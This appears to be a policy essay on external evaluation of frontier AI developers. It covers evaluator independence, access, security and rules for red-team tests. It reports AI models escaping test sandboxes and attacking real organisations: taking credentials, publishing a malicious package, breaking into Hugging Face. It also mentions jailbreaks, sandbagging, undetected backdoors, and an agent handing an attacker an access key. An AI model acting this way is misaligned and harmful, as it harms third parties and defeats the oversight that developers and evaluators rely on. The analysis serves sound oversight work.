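Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They allow the company to pay at the two lower levels, which is practical because few other sources of money exist today. But the lowest level rests largely on the company's word, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a lenient judgement there. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the nonprofit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could do some of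 what the rechecks did in Gujarat.

Evaluators have asked for stricter limits on commercial ties. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also called for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The conditions do not forbid developers from paying evaluators a fee, and they set no figure for "significant".

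The signatories included the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. Their organisations may compete with consulting firms for this work, so a ban on commercial ties could benefit them. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but evaluators should disclose their interests here as elsewhere.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied directly to the clause on other business. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". OpenAI says developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, according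 to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Disclosure tells readers about a conflict but leaves the incentive in place. Pooled money would do more, but an evaluator chosen by the developer would still have a reason to please it.

Developers' existing safety policies largely lack mechanisms for independent oversight, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. An outside evaluator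 at such a company may find that no executive is responsible for acting on its findings.

Companies could promise more by adopting practices that competitors already have. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of written commitments, a company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 75% on governance, while the median score was 20%. A company may do more or less than it promises in writing, and the scores predate the pledges of autumn 2026.

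### Accenture, METR and Goodfire

Anthropic's choice of Accenture is the clearest test of the letter's conditions. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and AFP reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. The letter allows a direct fee that does not depend on the findings. But Anthropic and Accenture announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 and have a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. That looks hard to reconcile with a ban on other significant business. Accenture's managers would know when they read a draft that a damaging report could put customers off Anthropic's models and reduce the joint group's sales.

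Accenture's size is a point in its favour. A large consulting firm could probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small firm that depended on Anthropic's fees might not. It can also assign staff to a new project much faster than a nonprofit can recruit them. But Reuters reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, which would presumably include Accenture. In that case, Anthropic would select and pay the evaluator, share a business with it and approve its reports.

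The investment of one billion dollars over five years comes to $200 million a year, far more than the several million that Brundage and colleagues expect even the most demanding audits to cost. Tom's Guide describes the money as investment in AI safety, which could cover much more than evaluation. If Anthropic published how much of it Accenture will receive as fees, readers could better judge how much the firm stands to lose.

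METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It can therefore stop working with a developer without losing income, though it would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's policy on funding answers only part of that criticism, because a friendship or a shared outlook can also influence a judgement. A list of relevant shareholdings, past jobs and close relationships for each project would let readers assess the ties themselves. Familiarity can also grow through the work. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October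 2025 and November 2026 and now knows the company unusually well, but if Anthropic adopts METR's advice, METR may later have to judge its own recommendations.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks more like a supplier than an independent evaluator. In its November announcement of embedded assessors, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will use its own platform for the analysis and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and welcomes it as extra help for OpenAI.

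Mowshowitz also relays a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Neither company appears to have confirmed this. If it is true, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the firm might still hope for a better offer and so have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The letter's ban on ownership would not cover an unsuccessful bid. OpenAI could avoid most of the difficulty by calling Goodfire a contractor and not citing its work as independent evidence that the models are safe.

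### The shortage of evaluators

Strict rules could leave developers with nobody to hire. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that suddenly have to serve a multitrillion-dollar industry. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned by working for or alongside a developer, so long cooling-off periods would exclude some of the best candidates. A ban on other business would hurt commercial firms most, because testing alone may not bring in enough revenue to sustain them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model.

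Developers may be making the shortage of evaluators worse. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also reduce the number of evaluators available and make each one more dependent on a single company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have varied sources of income. Separate teams within the evaluator, with no access to each other's files, would protect most secrets with less effect on evaluators' availability and independence.

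The shortage is a good reason to keep cooling-off periods short and to allow developers to pay fees for now. It does not justify letting developers own their evaluators or pay according to the findings, because an evaluator needs neither arrangement to do the work. Commercial ties are harder to judge, since a firm with such ties may be the only one with a particular skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. A specialist with commercial ties could run narrow tests that others can repeat, under a lead evaluator who has no such ties and interprets the results. A developer that claims it had no alternative to a business partner could also name the other evaluators it approached and explain why they were unsuitable.

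The supply of evaluators also depends on what the work pays. In Gujarat, the new rules set a fee that covered the cost of an honest audit, and in both years more auditors wanted to take part than the scheme could use. But these auditors were already qualified, and AI evaluators will take longer to train.

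## Deciding how much an outsider may see

Once a developer has chosen an evaluator, the two have to agree on access, which has several parts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. An evaluator might have a complete copy of a model but not know how the company uses it, or have hundreds of documents but only three days to read them. Computing power and the place of work also affect what an evaluator can find. A developer can decide each part of access separately, so a good reason for withholding training data does not justify limiting the evaluator to a week.

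### What black-box tests can miss

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access to a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box testing works on any kind of model, and an auditor can easily repeat a test many times. The paper also warns that overly broad access could weaken a company's competitive position or help attackers exploit the system.

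Black-box tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at ruling it out. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one run in 1,000. An evaluator who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The evaluator must also happen to use the kind of prompt that triggers it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

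*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can examine a model much more thoroughly if they can see its internals. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. Audit reports should state what access the auditors had, because a clean result from black-box testing is weaker evidence than the same result from a deeper examination.

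*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. That is hard to dispute, but a developer still has to decide whether the extra scrutiny in a particular test is worth the risk. That depends on what each kind of access would add.

### Model versions and internals

Developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until release, so an evaluator may test something the public never uses. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its external red teaming had confirmed the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for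 cyber attacks. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it had to take OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

Evaluators can also learn from model versions that the public never gets. A "helpful-only" model, which refuses no request, shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards. Checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, can show when a behaviour first appeared. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers supplied their most capable internal models, whose risks begin when the company's own staff start using them. Criminals would most like to steal these unreleased versions, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyber attack.

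Some of the most useful access to a model's internals reveals far less than the weights would. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to the candidates and then choosing one. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate directly how likely a short forbidden answer is, instead of running the model thousands of times to see whether the answer appears. The risk is that someone could also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and details of its design.

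Fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the worst a model could do, because further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that the team that tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning in 2023 said a reliable judgement would require it. But attackers could reuse an evaluator's fine-tuning data or notes on defeating the safeguards if these leaked.

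Full white-box access lets an evaluator look for internal signs that a model is lying, or alter its calculations to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think this allows the most accurate evaluations and carries the greatest security risk, since a skilled outsider might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. But evaluators can do much of this work without a copy of the weights, by sending their analyses to the developer's servers through a restricted interface or running them at the developer's offices.

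### Training data and documents

Information about the training data helps an evaluator decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If a model does badly on questions about dangerous viruses, the developer may have removed the relevant papers from its training data, or the model may be sandbagging. A model that does well on a safety test may have seen the test during training. The security team worries that competitors could copy the company's methods of selecting and filtering data, which are expensive to develop.

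Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe several options between secrecy and full disclosure, from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the data. With a search tool that showed only whether a given document was present, an evaluator could answer many questions while learning little about how the company had assembled the data.

Documents show how the developer reached its conclusions. For instance, a developer might report only the results of tests with the safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone with a working jailbreak. An evaluator with the full test reports could notice this. But the same reports may contain hazardous biological details or describe weaknesses in the safeguards, so the security team has good reason to control who keeps copies.

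A developer can instead provide an attestation, a formal statement confirming a particular point. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A thief would learn almost nothing from such a statement, but the evaluator has to trust the company.

### Computing power and time

An evaluator with more computing power can do more runs, and so can hope to find rarer behaviours. A limit on how quickly an account can send requests also restricts the number of runs. Developers often give evaluators free use of their models, which lowers evaluators' costs but makes a stolen account more valuable.

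Time affects which tests an evaluator can attempt. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools. They usually can't design new tests for the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

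*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists much shorter periods. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, received its first copy of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment, partly because of the time needed to develop the experiments. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a confident report based on a few days' work would have been.

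Giving evaluators longer access delays launches and takes up more of the supervising staff's time. It also gives thieves longer to use a stolen password, although accounts that expire automatically reduce this problem. An evaluator who starts a month before launch will probably test a version that the developer later changes. A long examination of an early version, followed by a short recheck of the final one, would give evaluators time to work and still test the last changes.

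### Six days at OpenAI

A shortage of time can limit evaluators even after a company has let them in, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, and that two further invitations brought the total to six. The European code would allow more than three times as long for an ordinary model evaluation.

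Three people could not read all the material in that time, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often missed key details. The team could have run more agents with more computing power, but it would still have lacked time to check their work.

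The investigators also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They had to ask OpenAI how it had constructed the datasets they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, most of the work concerned the week from 7 to 13 July, and earlier episodes during training were out of scope. The findings are therefore useful evidence about that week but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's agents behaved at other times.

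An evaluator already working inside the company could have started sooner. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators would already know the systems and have legal agreements in place when an incident happened. This practical argument for long-term access should also appeal to security teams, who might otherwise have to negotiate contracts and set up laptops for outsiders during an emergency.

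### The security team's case for caution

Anything a developer gives an evaluator is only as safe as the evaluator's own defences. METR is an attractive target because it holds confidential material from several developers. It had two security incidents in spring 2026, the theft of an access key and the later probing of its systems, and considers both near misses (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet behind a Google login, but a fault in the server's AI-written application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the access key, which the agent provided. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of computing on publicly available models.

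METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work also involves very heavy use and frequent error messages. The developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. A bug made unpublished results accessible, and the database contained some sensitive model outputs that METR had put there by mistake.

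An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had also probed this part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft.

These incidents justify some caution about remote access, since in both cases the weakness was something METR had exposed to the internet. They also show that dividing up access can limit the damage. The researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive models or data, so the thief had none either. In May this division partly failed, because sensitive outputs had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive ones.

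METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, describes the rules meant to keep such material apart. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know its real name. Only the researchers evaluating a model can run it or see its outputs, and they work from a private copy of METR's code.

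Much of the training concerns ordinary conversation. New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that a meeting title on a room-booking screen can reveal a secret. It also warns that confirming METR does not have access to a model can reveal one, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

METR's technical controls include logins that work only from approved devices, restrictions on the software its computers can run, and automatic monitoring for signs of intrusion. Few of these could protect a key on a researcher's personal server. After the theft, METR clarified its policy on putting credentials on outside equipment and added spending alerts where it could, and it has since hired a security lead. A developer checking an evaluator's security should therefore read the policy and also ask where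 staff actually do their work.

The security team should also compare an evaluator with an employee who has the same access, since employees can leak secrets too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators could pose less risk than employees in some respects, if their contracts made them wait before joining a competitor. Many employees can join one without waiting. But an evaluator that works with several developers can carry know-how between them without anyone changing jobs or meaning to reveal anything.

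### Secure rooms and secure enclaves

Working on site solves part of the security problem. A remote evaluator usually needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief could use from anywhere. On site, the company can supply the computers and check what leaves the building. During a separate exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026, evaluators from METR and Redwood had escorts and used company devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

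Other industries have used similar arrangements for years. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points in a facility, and the host country can send someone with them. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, which logs every visit and lets nobody take a copy away.

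On-site work also helps the evaluator. A developer can build a replica of its internal systems for remote testing, but those systems change constantly, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether the replica is up to date. An evaluator in the office can examine the real system and put questions to the person who built it. The disadvantage for the security team is that people in an office overhear conversations and see other people's screens. The company can seat evaluators away from unrelated projects, but those who sit too far from everyone lose some of the benefit of being there.

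Many of the standard precautions take their names from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues define a clean team as people who can see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware, can run an evaluation without revealing either side's material to the other. The developer puts in its model and the evaluator puts in its test questions. Both receive the score, but the evaluator doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the questions, which it might otherwise use to train the model to pass.

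*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports what it calls the first successful test of this kind on a proprietary frontier-class model. The human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced the extra computing as the main obstacle. Models with trillions of parameters would need many linked machines, which remains a goal for later work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention another inconvenience: all the parties have to be online at the same time.

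Enclaves work best for tests that an evaluator can write in advance. They are less useful for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where the team worked out its questions as it went. A developer could use enclaves for routine tests and keep its secure rooms and escorts for open-ended investigations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what companies use, so a security team that refuses access as too dangerous should be able to say which of these controls it has considered.

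### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilot

A developer can offer evaluators standard packages of access or negotiate terms for each project. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three standard levels. The lowest provides black-box access and little information, for minor updates, and the highest provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for models far more capable than their predecessors. Standard levels save negotiating time and make audits easier to compare. However, each level sets access and information together, which may not suit every project. An evaluator studying how a company supervises its AI agents, for example, may need many documents but very little access to weights.

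Anthropic is developing packages, and OpenAI has set terms for each task. Reuters reported Anthropic's terms in October 2026. Most public information about OpenAI's terms comes from its 16 November announcement and the evaluators' statements, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the company sets access | Three tiers, from narrow investigations to employee-like access | Separately for each assessment |
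| Who takes part | Six METR staff in the top tier; SecureBio in the lowest | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | METR: internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. SecureBio: material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as the task requires |
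| Where they work | METR has company hardware and office space | Some work inside OpenAI; published details vary |
| What stays closed | For METR: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material outside the agreed task, and internal Slack messages; Apollo may face further refusals on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |

The two companies also differ in how much they let outsiders talk with staff and publish, which can matter as much as access to systems. METR's access at Anthropic is an exception so far. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited access.

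Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect its model architecture, the design of the network, but in some cases that design could affect safety. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who relied on its chain of thought would want to know. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that a major cause of disputes is information like this, which companies consider crucial intellectual property but which also bears on risk.

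OpenAI's assessments vary in depth. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can test checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training.

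Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators on 12 September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

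Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluator's team, and that OpenAI admits in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge.

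OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns to help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the pledge. An employee studying the same questions would probably be able to read the relevant Slack channels and wouldn't need a new agreement to look at a second training run. But employees don't see everything either, so "employee-like" access is vague unless it specifies which kind of employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest comparing evaluators with staff who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to the first standard.

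OpenAI's point about standards is a less convincing explanation for the limits, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. Caution might be a better explanation, since a company still dealing with a serious security failure has reason to add outsiders slowly. If so, OpenAI could say which kinds of access it plans to add and what has to happen first. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers grant whatever access evaluators request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason. If OpenAI refused access to Slack to protect unrelated secrets, the evaluator could then ask for a search of particular channels. If OpenAI was worried about copies leaving the building, the evaluator could ask to read the messages under supervision on a company laptop.

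## Setting the rules of a test, and who answers when it goes wrong

Developers and evaluators need to agree on what an evaluator may do with its access. Security firms set this out in written rules of engagement, which cover a test's targets, methods, times, contacts and conditions for stopping. Between January and July 2026, several models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, which showed AI developers what can happen when those limits are unclear. The developers and testers later gave different accounts of who was at fault.

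### What AI testers can borrow from security firms

Conventional security red teams have decades of practice in writing rules for their tests. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams should adopt their practices instead of starting from scratch. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and its host agree on terms before testing starts. This finding may overstate the difference, because researchers often leave contracts out of their papers, and an academic who tests a public chatbot has no host to negotiate with.

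Sinha and colleagues list duties for each side. The host defines the scope of the test and the results it wants, grants reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. The red team uses its experience to improve the rules, follows them, and reports flaws through the agreed procedure. The host also establishes who will handle coordinated disclosure and keeps the red team informed of progress. Poorly coordinated disclosure can leave other companies exposed. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

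The list needs changes before AI evaluators can use it. It requires testers to put the host's goals first, which suits a hired red team but not an evaluator whose report the public relies on. It also gives neither side a duty to third parties that the test might harm. And because ordinary rules restrain people, while a model in a hacking test may take thousands of actions that no person approves, the limits have to appear in the model's instructions and network settings as well as in the contract.

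### The rules, from goal to closing meeting

The goal of a test works best as a specific question, such as "Can a stranger's email make the assistant send out a customer's files?" With a goal like "Look for weaknesses in the assistant", the team can't tell when the test is finished. The goal should also describe the attacker the team is imitating, since a teenager and a foreign intelligence service would try different things.

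The list of targets names the model version, accounts and machines that testers may attack, and puts everything else out of bounds. Listing only the forbidden targets is riskier because nobody can think of them all. The rules should also forbid some actions against permitted targets, such as interrupting a service that customers are using. When an AI model carries out the attack, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends phrasing its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake, whereas the claim would then be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

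The host also decides which of its staff to tell about the test. If nobody on the team that watches for intruders knows, they may spend a night investigating it or call the police. If everyone on the team knows, the test can't show how well they would respond to a real attack. Telling one senior member of the team usually solves both problems.

Each side names an emergency contact and a deputy, either of whom can stop the test at any hour without asking anyone else. The conditions for stopping should be events a tired person can recognise, such as a connection to an unlisted machine or the appearance of real personal data. If the condition is something like "unacceptable risk", people may argue about whether it has been met when they need to act quickly.

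Rules on data cover what testers may keep, where they keep it and when they delete it. Deleting data quickly protects secrets but also destroys evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic found a breach that had happened during a test in January, and it could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

At the closing meeting, the testers demonstrate their findings to the engineers who will make the repairs. Holding the meeting before the testers write their report lets the engineers correct factual mistakes. The two sides should also write down any disagreements, because they may remember them differently by the time the report comes out.

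### A model agreement for a two-week test

Suppose a developer invites four outsiders to test an unreleased AI agent that answers customers' email. The testers build the simulated company in which the agent will work. A short agreement, with invented details, might contain these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether an email from a stranger can make the agent send a customer's files outside the company. |
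| Timetable | Ten working days: two to check the test network, seven to test and one for the closing meeting. If the developer delivers the agent late, the end date moves by the same number of days. |
| Targets | One named version of the agent, 20 fictional customer accounts and three listed servers. |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting real customers, interrupting live services or connecting to any unlisted machine. The agent's instructions repeat these limits. |
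| Who knows | The head of security, the product manager and one senior member of the team that watches for intruders. |
| Emergency contact | One named person and a deputy on each side, available by phone day and night. Any of the four may stop the test. |
| Conditions for stopping | A connection to an unlisted machine, real personal data or signs of a genuine intruder. Restarting requires written consent from both sides. |
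| Responsibility | The testers seal the network and check it. The developer repeats the check and signs the result. The testers monitor each run live. Each side pays for harm that results from failing to do its own job. |
| Warnings | Whoever notices a breach phones the other side within an hour. The developer warns affected outsiders within a day. |
| Data | The developer keeps full logs for a year. The testers delete their copies after 30 days, unless an investigation is under way. |
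| Closing meeting | The testers demonstrate each finding, and the developer names a person and a date for each repair. |
| Afterwards | The developer takes no legal action over work within these rules. The testers may publish after 90 days. |

Checking the network takes a fifth of the time, which the testers may resent, but two separate checks would probably catch an open connection that one side had assumed the other had closed. The developer's promise not to take legal action binds only the developer. If the agent broke into another company's server, that company could still sue either party, so the agreement has to settle who pays.

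### Short deadlines

Many real tests allow less time than this one. Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for testing models' hacking skills, typically has about 48 to 72 hours per evaluation, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations on several models. The time allowed is similar to the three working days the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, and far shorter than the European code's 20 business days.

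Irregular does not blame haste for the breaches in its tests. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet should take minutes, so a tight schedule would be a poor excuse for missing an open connection. Reading the logs takes much longer. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

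The developers responded to the breaches by asking for more precautions. Anthropic wants its partners to spend longer looking for gaps in their test environments before they begin. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Neither announcement promised more time or set a minimum testing period. Unless developers hand over their models earlier, the extra checks will leave less time for the tests.

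Testers have had longer when no launch was involved. Outside testers spent about three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing how the companies monitor their own AI agents, and METR reported weaknesses at both. METR's investigation of the breaches involving Claude will initially run for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

### Breaches in Irregular's tests

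Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have acknowledged that their models reached real organisations during tests by Irregular. Anthropic has published the most detail. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents and found three breaches, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information.

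Irregular built the test environments, which were connected to the internet, but Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access. Anthropic also ran the models without the usual protections against misuse so that the test would measure their full ability. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

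Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company, but missed this one because the web address was not widely known. It also says it left internet access on by accident. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Warnings then passed between the companies over several days. OpenAI says it heard about its case from Irregular on 29 July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. The table also includes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

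| Test | Date of breach | Warning between tester and developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | From April, with an earlier case in January | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July; the January case followed in September |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Not published | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Not published | Irregular told Meta in late July | 5 August |
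| Google's model at Irregular | May | Irregular told Google in late July | 18 September, after a press report |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at AISI | 25–28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |

The breaches took much longer to notice than to report. The first of Anthropic's original three dated from April, but Anthropic identified all three only on Friday 24 July. It notified Irregular and the victims the following Monday. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had detected anything. A rule requiring a warning within an hour would have brought the notifications forward by a weekend, but live monitoring might have caught the first breach about three months earlier.

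Google made no public statement until the *Wall Street Journal* reported its case. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google made sure the three organisations knew about it and worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. The Hindustan Times's *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that, according to a spokesperson, Google had also notified the authorities. Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had stopped itself each time and its safety checks had worked as intended. But the test's isolation had failed, and the public had an interest in knowing that even if the model then behaved well.

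### How the companies divided the blame

Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular, saying in a statement that a misconfiguration by the firm had inadvertently given the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but at the time it would not tell NPR (2026) what the model had done after it got out of the test environment. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable. Even if Meta's explanation is accurate, a developer that hires a specialist is still responsible for checking where its model will run.

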